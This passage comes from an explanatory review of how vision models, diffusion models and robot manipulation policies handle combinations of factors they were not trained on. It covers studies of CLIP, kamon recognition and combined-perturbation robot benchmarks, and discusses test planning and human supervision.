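Every pretrained encoder in the study did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all of them still depended on coverage. When Uselis and colleagues calculated the factor vectors from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, CLIP did best on colours and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. The best encoder exceeded 90% on some factor in every dataset, but no encoder was perfect.

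These tests withheld the combinations only from the readout's training data. The encoders' pretraining images may have included similar combinations, so the scores probably overstate how well the encoders handle combinations that are new to the whole model.

### Rare objects and rare pairs in web data

When a CLIP model is trained on a public collection, researchers can search the training data for a given combination of objects. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) does this for two standard sets of captioned photographs. The researchers counted an object as present in a training example if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then kept the test photographs and captions whose objects had each occurred in training, but never all together.

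Given a caption, CLIP had to rank the matching photograph among its top ten. It did this about as well for new combinations as for familiar ones. In the opposite direction, from photograph to caption, new combinations were slightly harder. The group could predict success from how often each object had occurred on its own, using the geometric mean of the frequencies. For two objects with 1,000,000 and 100 occurrences, this mean is

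√(1,000,000 × 100) = 10,000,

far below the ordinary average of about 500,000. A single rare object therefore pulls the prediction down sharply. The group concludes that CLIP learns objects independently of one another, and that collecting more examples of rare objects would improve recombination.

This is the most encouraging result for large-scale training, but the test is lenient. A photograph with five objects counts as new if the five never occurred together in the training data, even if every pair of them did. CLIP can often find the right photograph from one distinctive object. The study also covers only which objects are present, not which object has which colour.

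Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the pair matters as well. For each pair of words in the LAION-400M captions, they calculated the pointwise mutual information,

PMI(a, b) = log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ].

PMI is zero if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Dividing by the separate frequencies removes the effect of rare words. The researchers then used an image generator to draw 200,000 pairs of objects, one of which CLIP had to name. Accuracy rose with PMI (a correlation of 0.97), and was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Larger models hardly narrowed this gap, which was 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models and 13.4 for the largest.

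The image generator could be part of the problem if it draws unusual pairs badly. For *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini produce pictures that contradict expectations, and could use only 510 of 936. They accepted about 90% of the pictures with unusual colours or shapes, but only 36% of those with unusual numbers of objects. However, Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of a second object into real photographs, leaving the main object unchanged. Accuracy still differed by 10 points between likely and unlikely second objects.

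The two studies of CLIP are compatible. One checks whether the right photograph is among ten candidates, while the other uses a stricter test, whether the model's single best answer is right. The stricter test more easily reveals a weak dependence on the things an object usually appears with. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can recombine familiar objects, but less reliably as the pair becomes more unusual.

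Training on the unusual pairs fixed the problem only for images like those used in training. After Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with pasted objects, the gap on such photographs shrank from 10 points to 1, but the dependence on PMI barely changed on the generated images. This dependence also carried over to LLaVA, a model that uses CLIP's codes to answer questions about pictures.

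### When some exposure is worse than none

One might expect a model to recognise a sketch of a dog more easily after seeing sketches of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, trained CLIP models from scratch on controlled mixtures to test this. Every model saw photographs of all the objects. The test used sketches of objects that most of the models had never seen as sketches:

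| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| sketches of other objects that were possible answers | 19.2% |
| sketches of objects that were never possible answers | 27.1% |
| paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of other possible answers | 28.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of objects that were never possible answers | 36.9% |
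| other styles, and sketches including the tested objects | 44.3% |

Training on a variety of styles helped a great deal, even without sketches. Adding sketches of other possible answers slightly lowered the score. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was learning a shortcut. If all training sketches show cats or horses, it may learn that a sketch is always a cat or a horse. Their comparison supports this, because adding sketches of objects outside the list of answers, which can't teach that rule, raised the score by about 8 points. Adding combinations of style and object can therefore do harm if it creates a new correlation between the two.

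Even with the best mixture that left out the tested sketches, the model scored more than 7 points below the one that had seen them. Generalisation to Quickdraw, a collection of very rough doodles, failed even when training included a wide variety of other styles. The group traced this failure to the model's intermediate layers, where the doodles and other images shared few features.

### Drawing combinations withheld from training

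Diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise step by step, have the same difficulty. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained such models on rendered scenes with ten values for each of two factors in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They withheld 10, 30, 50 or 80 of the 100 combinations (k = 9, 7, 5 and 2) and kept the total number of images about the same. They used a separate classifier to check whether the generated scenes matched the request.

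The models had to give a sphere and a cube the right colours, draw the right number of spheres in a given colour, and place a coloured sphere at the right angle to another. Accuracy on withheld combinations fell in all three tasks as the group withheld more of them. Increasing the dataset from 10,000 to 100,000 images raised accuracy but did not stop the decline. The models were least accurate at k = 2, where the theorem guarantees perfect recombination for additive codes.

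Colours were the easiest to recombine and positions the hardest. With half the combinations withheld, the models tended to confuse similar colours, such as purple and red, or to draw one sphere too many or too few. Their errors in position had no clear pattern. The decline also appeared in more varied scenes with everyday objects. When asked for two objects that had never occurred together, the models often drew only one.

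More data didn't always help, even with familiar requests. In a simpler counting task, the models were nearly perfect after training on 2,000 images, which they had memorised. With 10,000 or 50,000 images, they couldn't memorise them all and had not yet learned to count, so accuracy dropped sharply. Accuracy recovered with 100,000 images.

### Recombining the parts of Japanese family crests

Sproat and Peluchetti (2026), in *KamonBench*, use a subject with a real vocabulary of parts. A Japanese family crest, or kamon, combines a motif such as a crab, an optional container such as a ring, and a modifier that shrinks the motif or arranges three copies of it. The researchers generated 20,000 crests from 3,513 motifs, 36 containers and six modifier settings, counting "unmodified" as one. They withheld either pairs of parts or complete triples, while each part still appeared in training. The table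 shows the percentage of crests for which a model named every part correctly:

| Model | Ordinary test | New container and motif | New modifier and motif | New triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 94 | 92 | 90 | 93 |
| VGG, with learned masks | 82 | 71 | 59 | 77 |
| VGG, without masks | 73 | 57 | 33 | 71 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55 | 44 | 28 | 49 |

VGG is an older convolutional network that uses learned masks to focus on different parts of the crest. Qwen3-VL-4B is a general vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, about 40 times as many as the vision transformer. All four models also trained on the crests.

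In the ordinary test, 85% of the crests are triples absent from training, so it already tests recombination, and withholding triples on purpose made little difference for that reason. New pairs of modifier and motif were the hardest for every model, probably because a modifier changes the motif's size or arrangement, while a container only surrounds it.

The errors were largely modular, in that the models nearly always named the container and modifier correctly but got the motif wrong. Motifs are harder partly because there are thousands to choose from, but this doesn't fully explain the errors, since Qwen3-VL-4B recognised 93% of motifs shown alone and only 56% of the same motifs in complete crests.

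How the model was trained mattered more than its size. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 61% on the ordinary test, and the smaller one scored 55%. Longer training and a dedicated output symbol for each part raised the smaller model's score to 92%. Sproat and Peluchetti did not test this improved version on the withheld combinations, so Qwen's low scores there may partly reflect too little training.

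Three of the four models got none of the 114 real crests from old prints and Wikimedia completely right, and the fourth got one, although nearly all the parts had occurred in training. The real crests look different from the generated ones, and learning to recombine parts in one style did not prepare the models to do so in another.

### Models with unknown training data

Sproat and Peluchetti also showed 20 generated crests to two leading commercial models of spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, after giving them five examples with descriptions. Claude described none correctly and GPT described one, though both sometimes named a container or motif. The task required the specialised Japanese vocabulary of crests, so these failures may come from gaps in vocabulary as much as from an inability to recombine parts. In an easier task that explained the parts first, GPT made 3 errors on ten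 crests and Claude made 10. Of 32 people who took the same test, most without any knowledge of crests, 44% did at least as well as GPT.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) avoids the problem of vocabulary by using everyday pictures. It compares models' answers about ordinary pictures with their answers about versions altered to contradict what one would expect. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the ordinary pictures to 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. Most of the wrong answers would have been right for the usual version of the scene. Showing the original and altered pictures together helped many of the models tested, but only partly. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, so their successors may score differently.

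Neither study can settle whether such models recombine factors, because the models' developers do not publish the training data. If a commercial model correctly describes a strange picture, it may have seen similar ones in training. A failure is more informative, because a model that identifies a feature correctly in ordinary pictures but not in unusual ones does not recognise that feature independently of its surroundings, whatever its training data contained. Researchers still can't tell whether the combination was rare or missing in the training data, so they don't know whether a few more examples would fix the failure.

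The same gap affects many models whose weights are public. OpenAI released its original CLIP models but not their training images, so researchers who want to know which combinations a model was trained on use versions trained on LAION-400M instead. The strongest current models have no such substitute, and the available evidence doesn't show how they would handle combinations they weren't trained on.

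## What do these error patterns mean for using a model in the world?

A model with modular errors can still be useful when one factor is unfamiliar, if the user knows which output to distrust and the task doesn't need that output. Suppose a robot estimates an object's colour, its position on a table and its height above the floor. The tables in its training images were 60 to 80 cm high, with an average of 70 cm. When the object is on a table 95 cm high, the robot gets the colour and position right but estimates the height as 77 cm.

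This is how the networks tested by Schott and colleagues typically behaved when one factor went beyond its training range. Their paper contains no rule for deciding when such a network is fit for use, so any advice about the robot takes further steps:

| Statement about the robot | Basis |
|---|---|
| Colour and position readings stay accurate | reported on average for one unfamiliar factor, with large differences between cases |
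| The height reading drifts towards the training average | reported for extrapolation |
| Different networks make similar height errors | reported |
| Someone can safely use colour and position without the height | inference |
| A range check and a second network will miss the error | inference |
| More training data on heights will correct it | inference, partly tested on robots |

Colour is probably safer than position here, because a higher table, like a higher camera, shifts the object in the picture.

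### Using the readings that stay accurate

Suppose the robot only has to count the red objects on each half of the table. It doesn't need the height for this. If it gets the colour right 98% of the time and the position 97% of the time, it gets both right in about 95% of cases.

To pick an object up, it needs all three readings. If the height is right only 40% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that everything is right is

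0.98 × 0.97 × 0.40 ≈ 0.38.

Whether the errors are independent hardly matters in this example. The chance that all three readings are correct can't exceed 0.40, the chance of a correct height, and it can't fall below 0.98 + 0.97 + 0.40 − 2 = 0.35, even if the errors never coincide. The average accuracy of the three readings is 78%, which makes the robot look far more reliable than it is, since it fails at most of its attempts. When a task needs every output to be correct, its success rate can't exceed the accuracy of the least accurate output.

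Modular errors also make faults easier to trace. An engineer who finds correct colours and positions in the records of failed attempts can check the height first, and perhaps replace only that reading with a measurement from a depth sensor.

Many current robots don't offer this advantage. Their control program, called a policy, is often a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. When the gripper misses, the engineer has no height reading to inspect, and has to find the factor that caused the failure by changing the conditions and watching whether the robot still succeeds.

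### Why the wrong height is hard to notice

A common safeguard is to reject any reading outside the range seen in training. The robot's reading of 77 cm passes because the training range was 60 to 80 cm. The true height would fail, but the robot never reports it. The gripper therefore heads for a point 18 cm below the table top.

Checking one network against a second is a weak safeguard for a similar reason. As an invented example, suppose that two networks agree on the height of 98% of familiar tables, and that familiar tables are nine times as common as unfamiliar ones. If the networks erred independently, they might agree on only 10% of the unfamiliar tables. Agreement would then raise the odds that a table is familiar from 9:1 to about 88:1. But if both networks' estimates shift towards 70 cm, they might agree on 80% of the unfamiliar tables, and agreement would raise the odds only to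 about 11:1. Schott and colleagues found that networks of very different designs made correlated errors.

Something similar may hold for whole robot policies. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) reports that three policies tested on a real robot arm tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses. The study measured success rates under each kind of change but did not check whether the policies made the same wrong movement.

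Correct readings can lead an operator to trust a wrong one. When a dirty lens spoils every reading at once, a correct colour is good evidence that the height is right too, and people who work with the robot may learn to rely on this. If errors are modular, a correct colour is almost no evidence that the height is right, so an operator who sees two readings confirmed may trust the third without good reason.

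A general alarm for unfamiliar pictures might go off at the 95 cm table, but the operator still wouldn't know which of the three readings to ignore. The experiments on modular errors don't solve this problem, because the researchers chose the unfamiliar factor and so always knew which one it was. A separate instrument, such as a depth sensor, can help. If it measures 95 cm, the operator knows that the table is unfamiliar and that the height is the reading to distrust. The sensor has faults too, but there is no reason for its readings to drift towards the average of the network's training images.

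### How many tests does a developer need?

A developer who wants to find the weak factors before the robot is deployed has to choose which conditions to test. If seven factors matter and each has five values, there are 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations. At one minute per trial, testing each once would take 54 days without a break.

The cheapest plan starts from one ordinary situation and changes a single factor at a time. Each factor has four other values, so this takes 1 + 7 × 4 = 29 tests. It is enough if every factor has its own separate effect on the robot's score:

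score = ordinary score + effect of factor 1 + … + effect of factor 7.

This formula has 29 unknowns, the ordinary score and 28 effects, and the 29 tests determine all of them. The developer can then calculate the score for each of the 78,125 combinations, apart from random variation between trials.

The formula fails when factors interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on the value of another. The developer can look for interactions by testing every pair of values from different factors together at least once. Seven factors form 21 pairs of factors, each with 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, for a total of 525. Each test covers 21 of these, so the plan needs at least 525 / 21 = 25 tests.

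For six factors, 25 tests are exactly enough. Number the values of each factor from 0 to 4, let a and b each run from 0 to 4, and set the six factors to

a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b,

starting again from 0 after 4. Any two of these numbers determine a and b, so each pair of values occurs exactly once. A seventh factor doesn't fit into this scheme and requires a few more tests.

| Plan | Tests | Pairs of values covered |
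|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 29 | 189 of 525 |
| Every pair | at least 25 | 525 of 525 |
| Every combination | 78,125 | 525 of 525 |

The first plan uses about the same number of tests but misses 336 pairs, exactly those in which both values differ from the ordinary situation. A robot could pass all of that plan's 29 tests and still fail whenever a high table and a moved camera occur together.

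A plan that covers every pair changes many factors at once in most tests, so a failure doesn't reveal which pair caused it. Measuring the size of every interaction would add 336 unknowns to the formula and require at least 365 tests. Because the plan covers only pairs, it can also miss a failure that needs three unusual values at once.

Covering combinations in this way is an established technique for testing ordinary software, developed in large part by researchers at NIST, the US standards institute. A developer can apply the same count to a learned model's training data by listing the pairs of values that the robot will meet in use and crossing off those that occurred in training. The remaining pairs are the ones to test first. A short list doesn't guarantee success, because covering a pair once doesn't prove that the model learned it. The count also depends on how the developer divides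 continuous factors. If one category contains every table above 80 cm, a single test at 82 cm covers the category but shows little about how the model will perform at 95 cm.

### Why harmless changes can be harmful together

Factors can interact in their effect on success even when their errors add up. Suppose the robot's gripper can tolerate a height error of 3 cm. Raising the table slightly makes the robot aim 2 cm too low, and so does moving the camera slightly. The robot succeeds with either change alone, but with both the error is 4 cm and it misses.

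If moving the camera instead makes the robot aim 4 cm too high, it fails the test in which only the camera moves. When the table is also higher, the two errors partly cancel, leaving 2 cm, and the robot succeeds. Single-factor tests can therefore overestimate or underestimate performance when factors change together.

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, looked for both outcomes in six vision-language-action policies. In simulation, they varied the camera, the lighting, the image quality, the robot's starting pose, the accuracy of its movements and the wording of the instruction. They prepared 400 cases at each of three severities. For each case, they tested every change alone and then all six together at the same settings. They call it an emergent failure if the robot passes all six separate tests but fails the joint one, and a compensated success if it fails at least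 one separate test but passes the joint one.

For OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of the cases were emergent failures and 13.75% were compensated successes, so almost the same share of cases passed the joint test as passed all six separate tests. The joint and separate outcomes differed in more than a quarter of the cases, but anyone comparing only the totals would conclude that the changes did not interact. The largest share in the study was 34.5%, for a policy called VLA-JEPA.

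Sawada and Kasahara also report that 75% of VLA-JEPA's joint failures at low severity came from cases that had passed every separate test. Because 88% of all cases had passed every separate test, about 88% of the joint failures would have come from such cases if the tests had no predictive value. The published rates imply that the robot failed the joint test in 11% of the cases that had passed every separate test and in 27% of the others. Passing the separate tests therefore indicates a lower risk, but the tests still miss most of the joint failures.

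Some of these changes in outcome may be chance, since VLA-JEPA chooses its movements partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole evaluation with another random seed, and the rates of both outcomes changed by less than three percentage points. But different cases may have failed each time, so chance may still have decided many individual outcomes. This objection doesn't apply to OpenVLA-OFT, which Sawada and Kasahara don't count among the policies that make random choices.

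Even for the separate tests, multiplying OpenVLA-OFT's six success rates at low severity underestimated the share of cases in which it passed all six by 4.6 percentage points. This calculation treats failures as independent, but the model's failures tended to fall on the same difficult cases.

### Tests on real robots

Real robots are slow to test, so researchers usually change one thing at a time. Gao and colleagues used 4 tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and 55 variations that each made a single change, such as to the height of the surface, the camera's position, the colour of the plate or the verb in the instruction. They ran each of three policies five times under each condition, for a total of 885 trials. Five attempts are too few to say much about a single variation, because a robot with a success rate of 60% has an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

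The group also checked whether policies that did well with one kind of change did well with another. The average correlation was 0.84 between kinds of change that affect only what the robot sees. It was 0.02 between broader categories, such as purely visual changes and changes that also require a different movement. A new surface height requires a different movement because the arm has to reach higher, so good results with unfamiliar colours are little evidence of how well a policy will handle unfamiliar heights.

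One of the few studies to test every combination of the factors it varied found no sign of interactions between them. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a policy on three tasks: picking up a block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a block inside. They then tested it with every combination of three table heights, three camera positions and all the object positions the arm could reach, in 2,331 trials of about a minute each. Training had covered only the lowest and highest tables, two of the three camera positions, and two of the four quarters of the table top.

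Each attempt's score reflected how far the robot got, for instance from 0 to 6 for the pot. Combining an unfamiliar camera position with an unfamiliar table height lowered the average score by about the sum of the drops each caused alone. Under these conditions, running 29 tests of the kind described above would have been sensible.

This does not contradict the simulated results. Liao and colleagues compared average scores, which can look additive even when many individual outcomes change in opposite directions. They also gave partial credit, which smooths the abrupt change from success to failure that makes small errors interact. Their changes were also mild. The unfamiliar table's height was midway between those of two familiar tables, an inch from each, so it tested interpolation, whereas the robot at the 95 cm table has to extrapolate. The group warns that the size of each change affects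 the comparison between factors. Performance was least sensitive to table height, but the height changed by an inch while the camera moved about two and a half feet.

Liao and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of trials needed. After 30 random tests, they used a statistical model to predict the robot's score for every untested combination and estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They then ran the test expected to be most informative, updated the model with the result, and repeated the process. With a budget of 100 trials, this method usually reached the accuracy of random testing 20 to 40 trials sooner. They measured accuracy by comparing the predictions with the results of the full evaluation.

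### When several changes are combined on purpose

Newer simulated benchmarks deliberately test combinations of disturbances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) has 42 kinds of disturbance: 22 are present from the start and 20 occur while the robot is working. Five policies had success rates of about 70% to 99% when tested on four of these disturbances one at a time. When the same four were combined into two pairs and one triple, all five policies' success rates fell to between 9% and 13%.

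Such a collapse may not be strong evidence of interaction, because all five policies scored close to 12.5% on all three combinations. The benchmark has eight test tasks, so 12.5% is one task in eight, and the same scores would appear if the combined disturbances made the other seven practically impossible for any policy. A less uniform result comes from π₀.₅, a widely used policy that coped well with a disturbance to the robot's state and with a reworded instruction separately, but succeeded in 17.5% of its attempts with both.

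*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) sorts 11 factors into three categories: what the robot sees, how the scene is arranged, and how the robot carries out its movements. It first tests each factor alone to find how strong a change must be to matter without making the task impossible. It then uses these results to prepare tests of a few selected combinations, which it runs on 12 policies. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 for a combination within one category to 2.9 for a combination across all three. Part of this drop would occur even if the factors did not interact, because more of them change at once.

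*Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) goes further by adding a condition that applies all its perturbations at once. This shows whether a policy still works in the worst case, but a failure doesn't reveal the cause. Sawada and Kasahara acknowledge that their joint test likewise can't show which smaller combination caused a failure. A developer who wants to fix the robot needs to test perturbations both separately and all together, and probably in some pairs too.

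### Does it help to collect data on the weak factor?

If only the height is wrong, the obvious remedy is to collect more training examples at other heights. Experiments with robots suggest that such targeted collection works, but unevenly. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the researchers trained π₀.₅ further on disturbed versions of eight tasks, with ten demonstrations per task, and tested it on other tasks:

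| Disturbance | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a new place | 61.9% | 68.8% |
| Target container in a new place | 71.0% | 73.2% |
| Obstacle in the way | 19.8% | 96.3% |
| Camera moved | 8.1% | 20.8% |
| Changed robot state | 78.7% | 91.7% |

The average rose by 22 points, but obstacles alone account for 15 of them. The camera was the weakest factor both before and after training. So a test can identify the factor that needs work without showing that more examples will fix it.

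Collecting new demonstrations in the worst conditions is not the best strategy either. Liao and colleagues compared conditions in which they had seen the robot fail during testing with conditions for which their statistical model most confidently predicted low scores. The robot did worse in the predicted conditions, averaging 0.23 out of 3 on the cup task, against 0.50 in the observed ones. But demonstrations in the observed conditions raised the average score over all conditions by 0.61 points, compared with 0.45 for demonstrations in the predicted ones.

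On the pot task, most of the predicted failures were at the lowest table. Adding demonstrations there helped the robot less at that height than at the highest table. With the camera on the right, its average score rose from 1.00 to 1.08 out of 6 at the lowest table and from 3.83 to 4.67 at the highest. The robot improved in nearly all the conditions where it received new demonstrations, but in most others it did not improve, and in a few it got worse. A developer who adds examples of high tables therefore has to test the familiar heights again.

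When a model fails under a combination of disturbances, training it on examples of single disturbances may not be enough. Xiao and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on demonstrations with a combination it had failed under, which raised its score under that combination by 31.8 points in new scenarios. Training on data from *LIBERO-Plus* that varied only one factor at a time raised the score by 10.9 points, even though that data included more successful demonstrations. The comparison favours the combined data, since the test used the same combination the group had chosen for training. It doesn't show that π₀.₅ would handle a different combination any better.

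### Operating limits and human supervision

A developer can also avoid unfamiliar heights by restricting where the robot works. In automated driving, the conditions a system is designed for, such as road types, speeds, weather and light, are called its operational design domain. The robot's domain might include only tables 60 to 80 cm high. Someone has to check the height with a measuring tape or a separate sensor, because the robot's own reading would wrongly put the 95 cm table within that range.

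A list of permitted ranges can still include combinations that were missing from the training data. The demonstrations for Liao and colleagues' robot came from the bottom left and top right quarters of the table. Together these quarters cover the table's full width and depth, so the rule "anywhere on the table" would pass a check of each coordinate separately. But half of the table had no demonstrations, and the robot's performance depended more on the object's position than on any other factor tested. Listing the permitted combinations is safer, though it makes the list longer.

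Limits on image quality are harder to write down because, as Saxena and colleagues found, disturbances that look mild to people can do more harm than obvious ones. Jeon and colleagues found that the hardest of several simultaneous shifts tends to dominate, so the limits should also cover the most harmful changes first.

The robot needs a safe response to conditions outside its limits. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a sudden disturbance raised the average success rate of four policies by 19 to 28 points, but lowered that of OpenVLA-OFT by 16. Returning the arm to its earlier pose made little difference to the four policies that pausing helped. The experimenters knew when to intervene because they caused the disturbances, but a robot in use would first have to detect the change. Pausing also can't help with a lasting problem, such as a table that is too high, so the robot would have to stop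 and call a person.

Schott and colleagues describe their study as basic research without a direct application, but they warn against automation without a human in the loop in safety-critical settings and in court rulings. The errors they found affect what that person needs to see. A supervisor who sees only the robot's three readings has no reason to object, because the colour and position are correct and the height of 77 cm looks ordinary. If the supervisor also had the camera picture and an independent height measurement, they could stop the arm before it hits the table.
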